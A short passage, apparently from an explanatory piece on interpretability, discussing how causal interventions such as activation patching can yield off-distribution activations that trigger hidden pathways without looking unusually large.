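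The patched activation (0, 2) also illustrates a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* documents that interventions can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. *Whose Effect Is It?* recounts a distinction between harmless departures, which lie in directions that don't affect behaviour, and pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. It adds that a learned swap can activate hidden pathways without producing an unusually large activation, because the change it makes is never longer than the full difference between the two originals. In the example, the patched activation has a length of 2, the same as a and b, so the problem would show up only by comparing the second coordinate with its values on ordinary prompts, not by checking the length.
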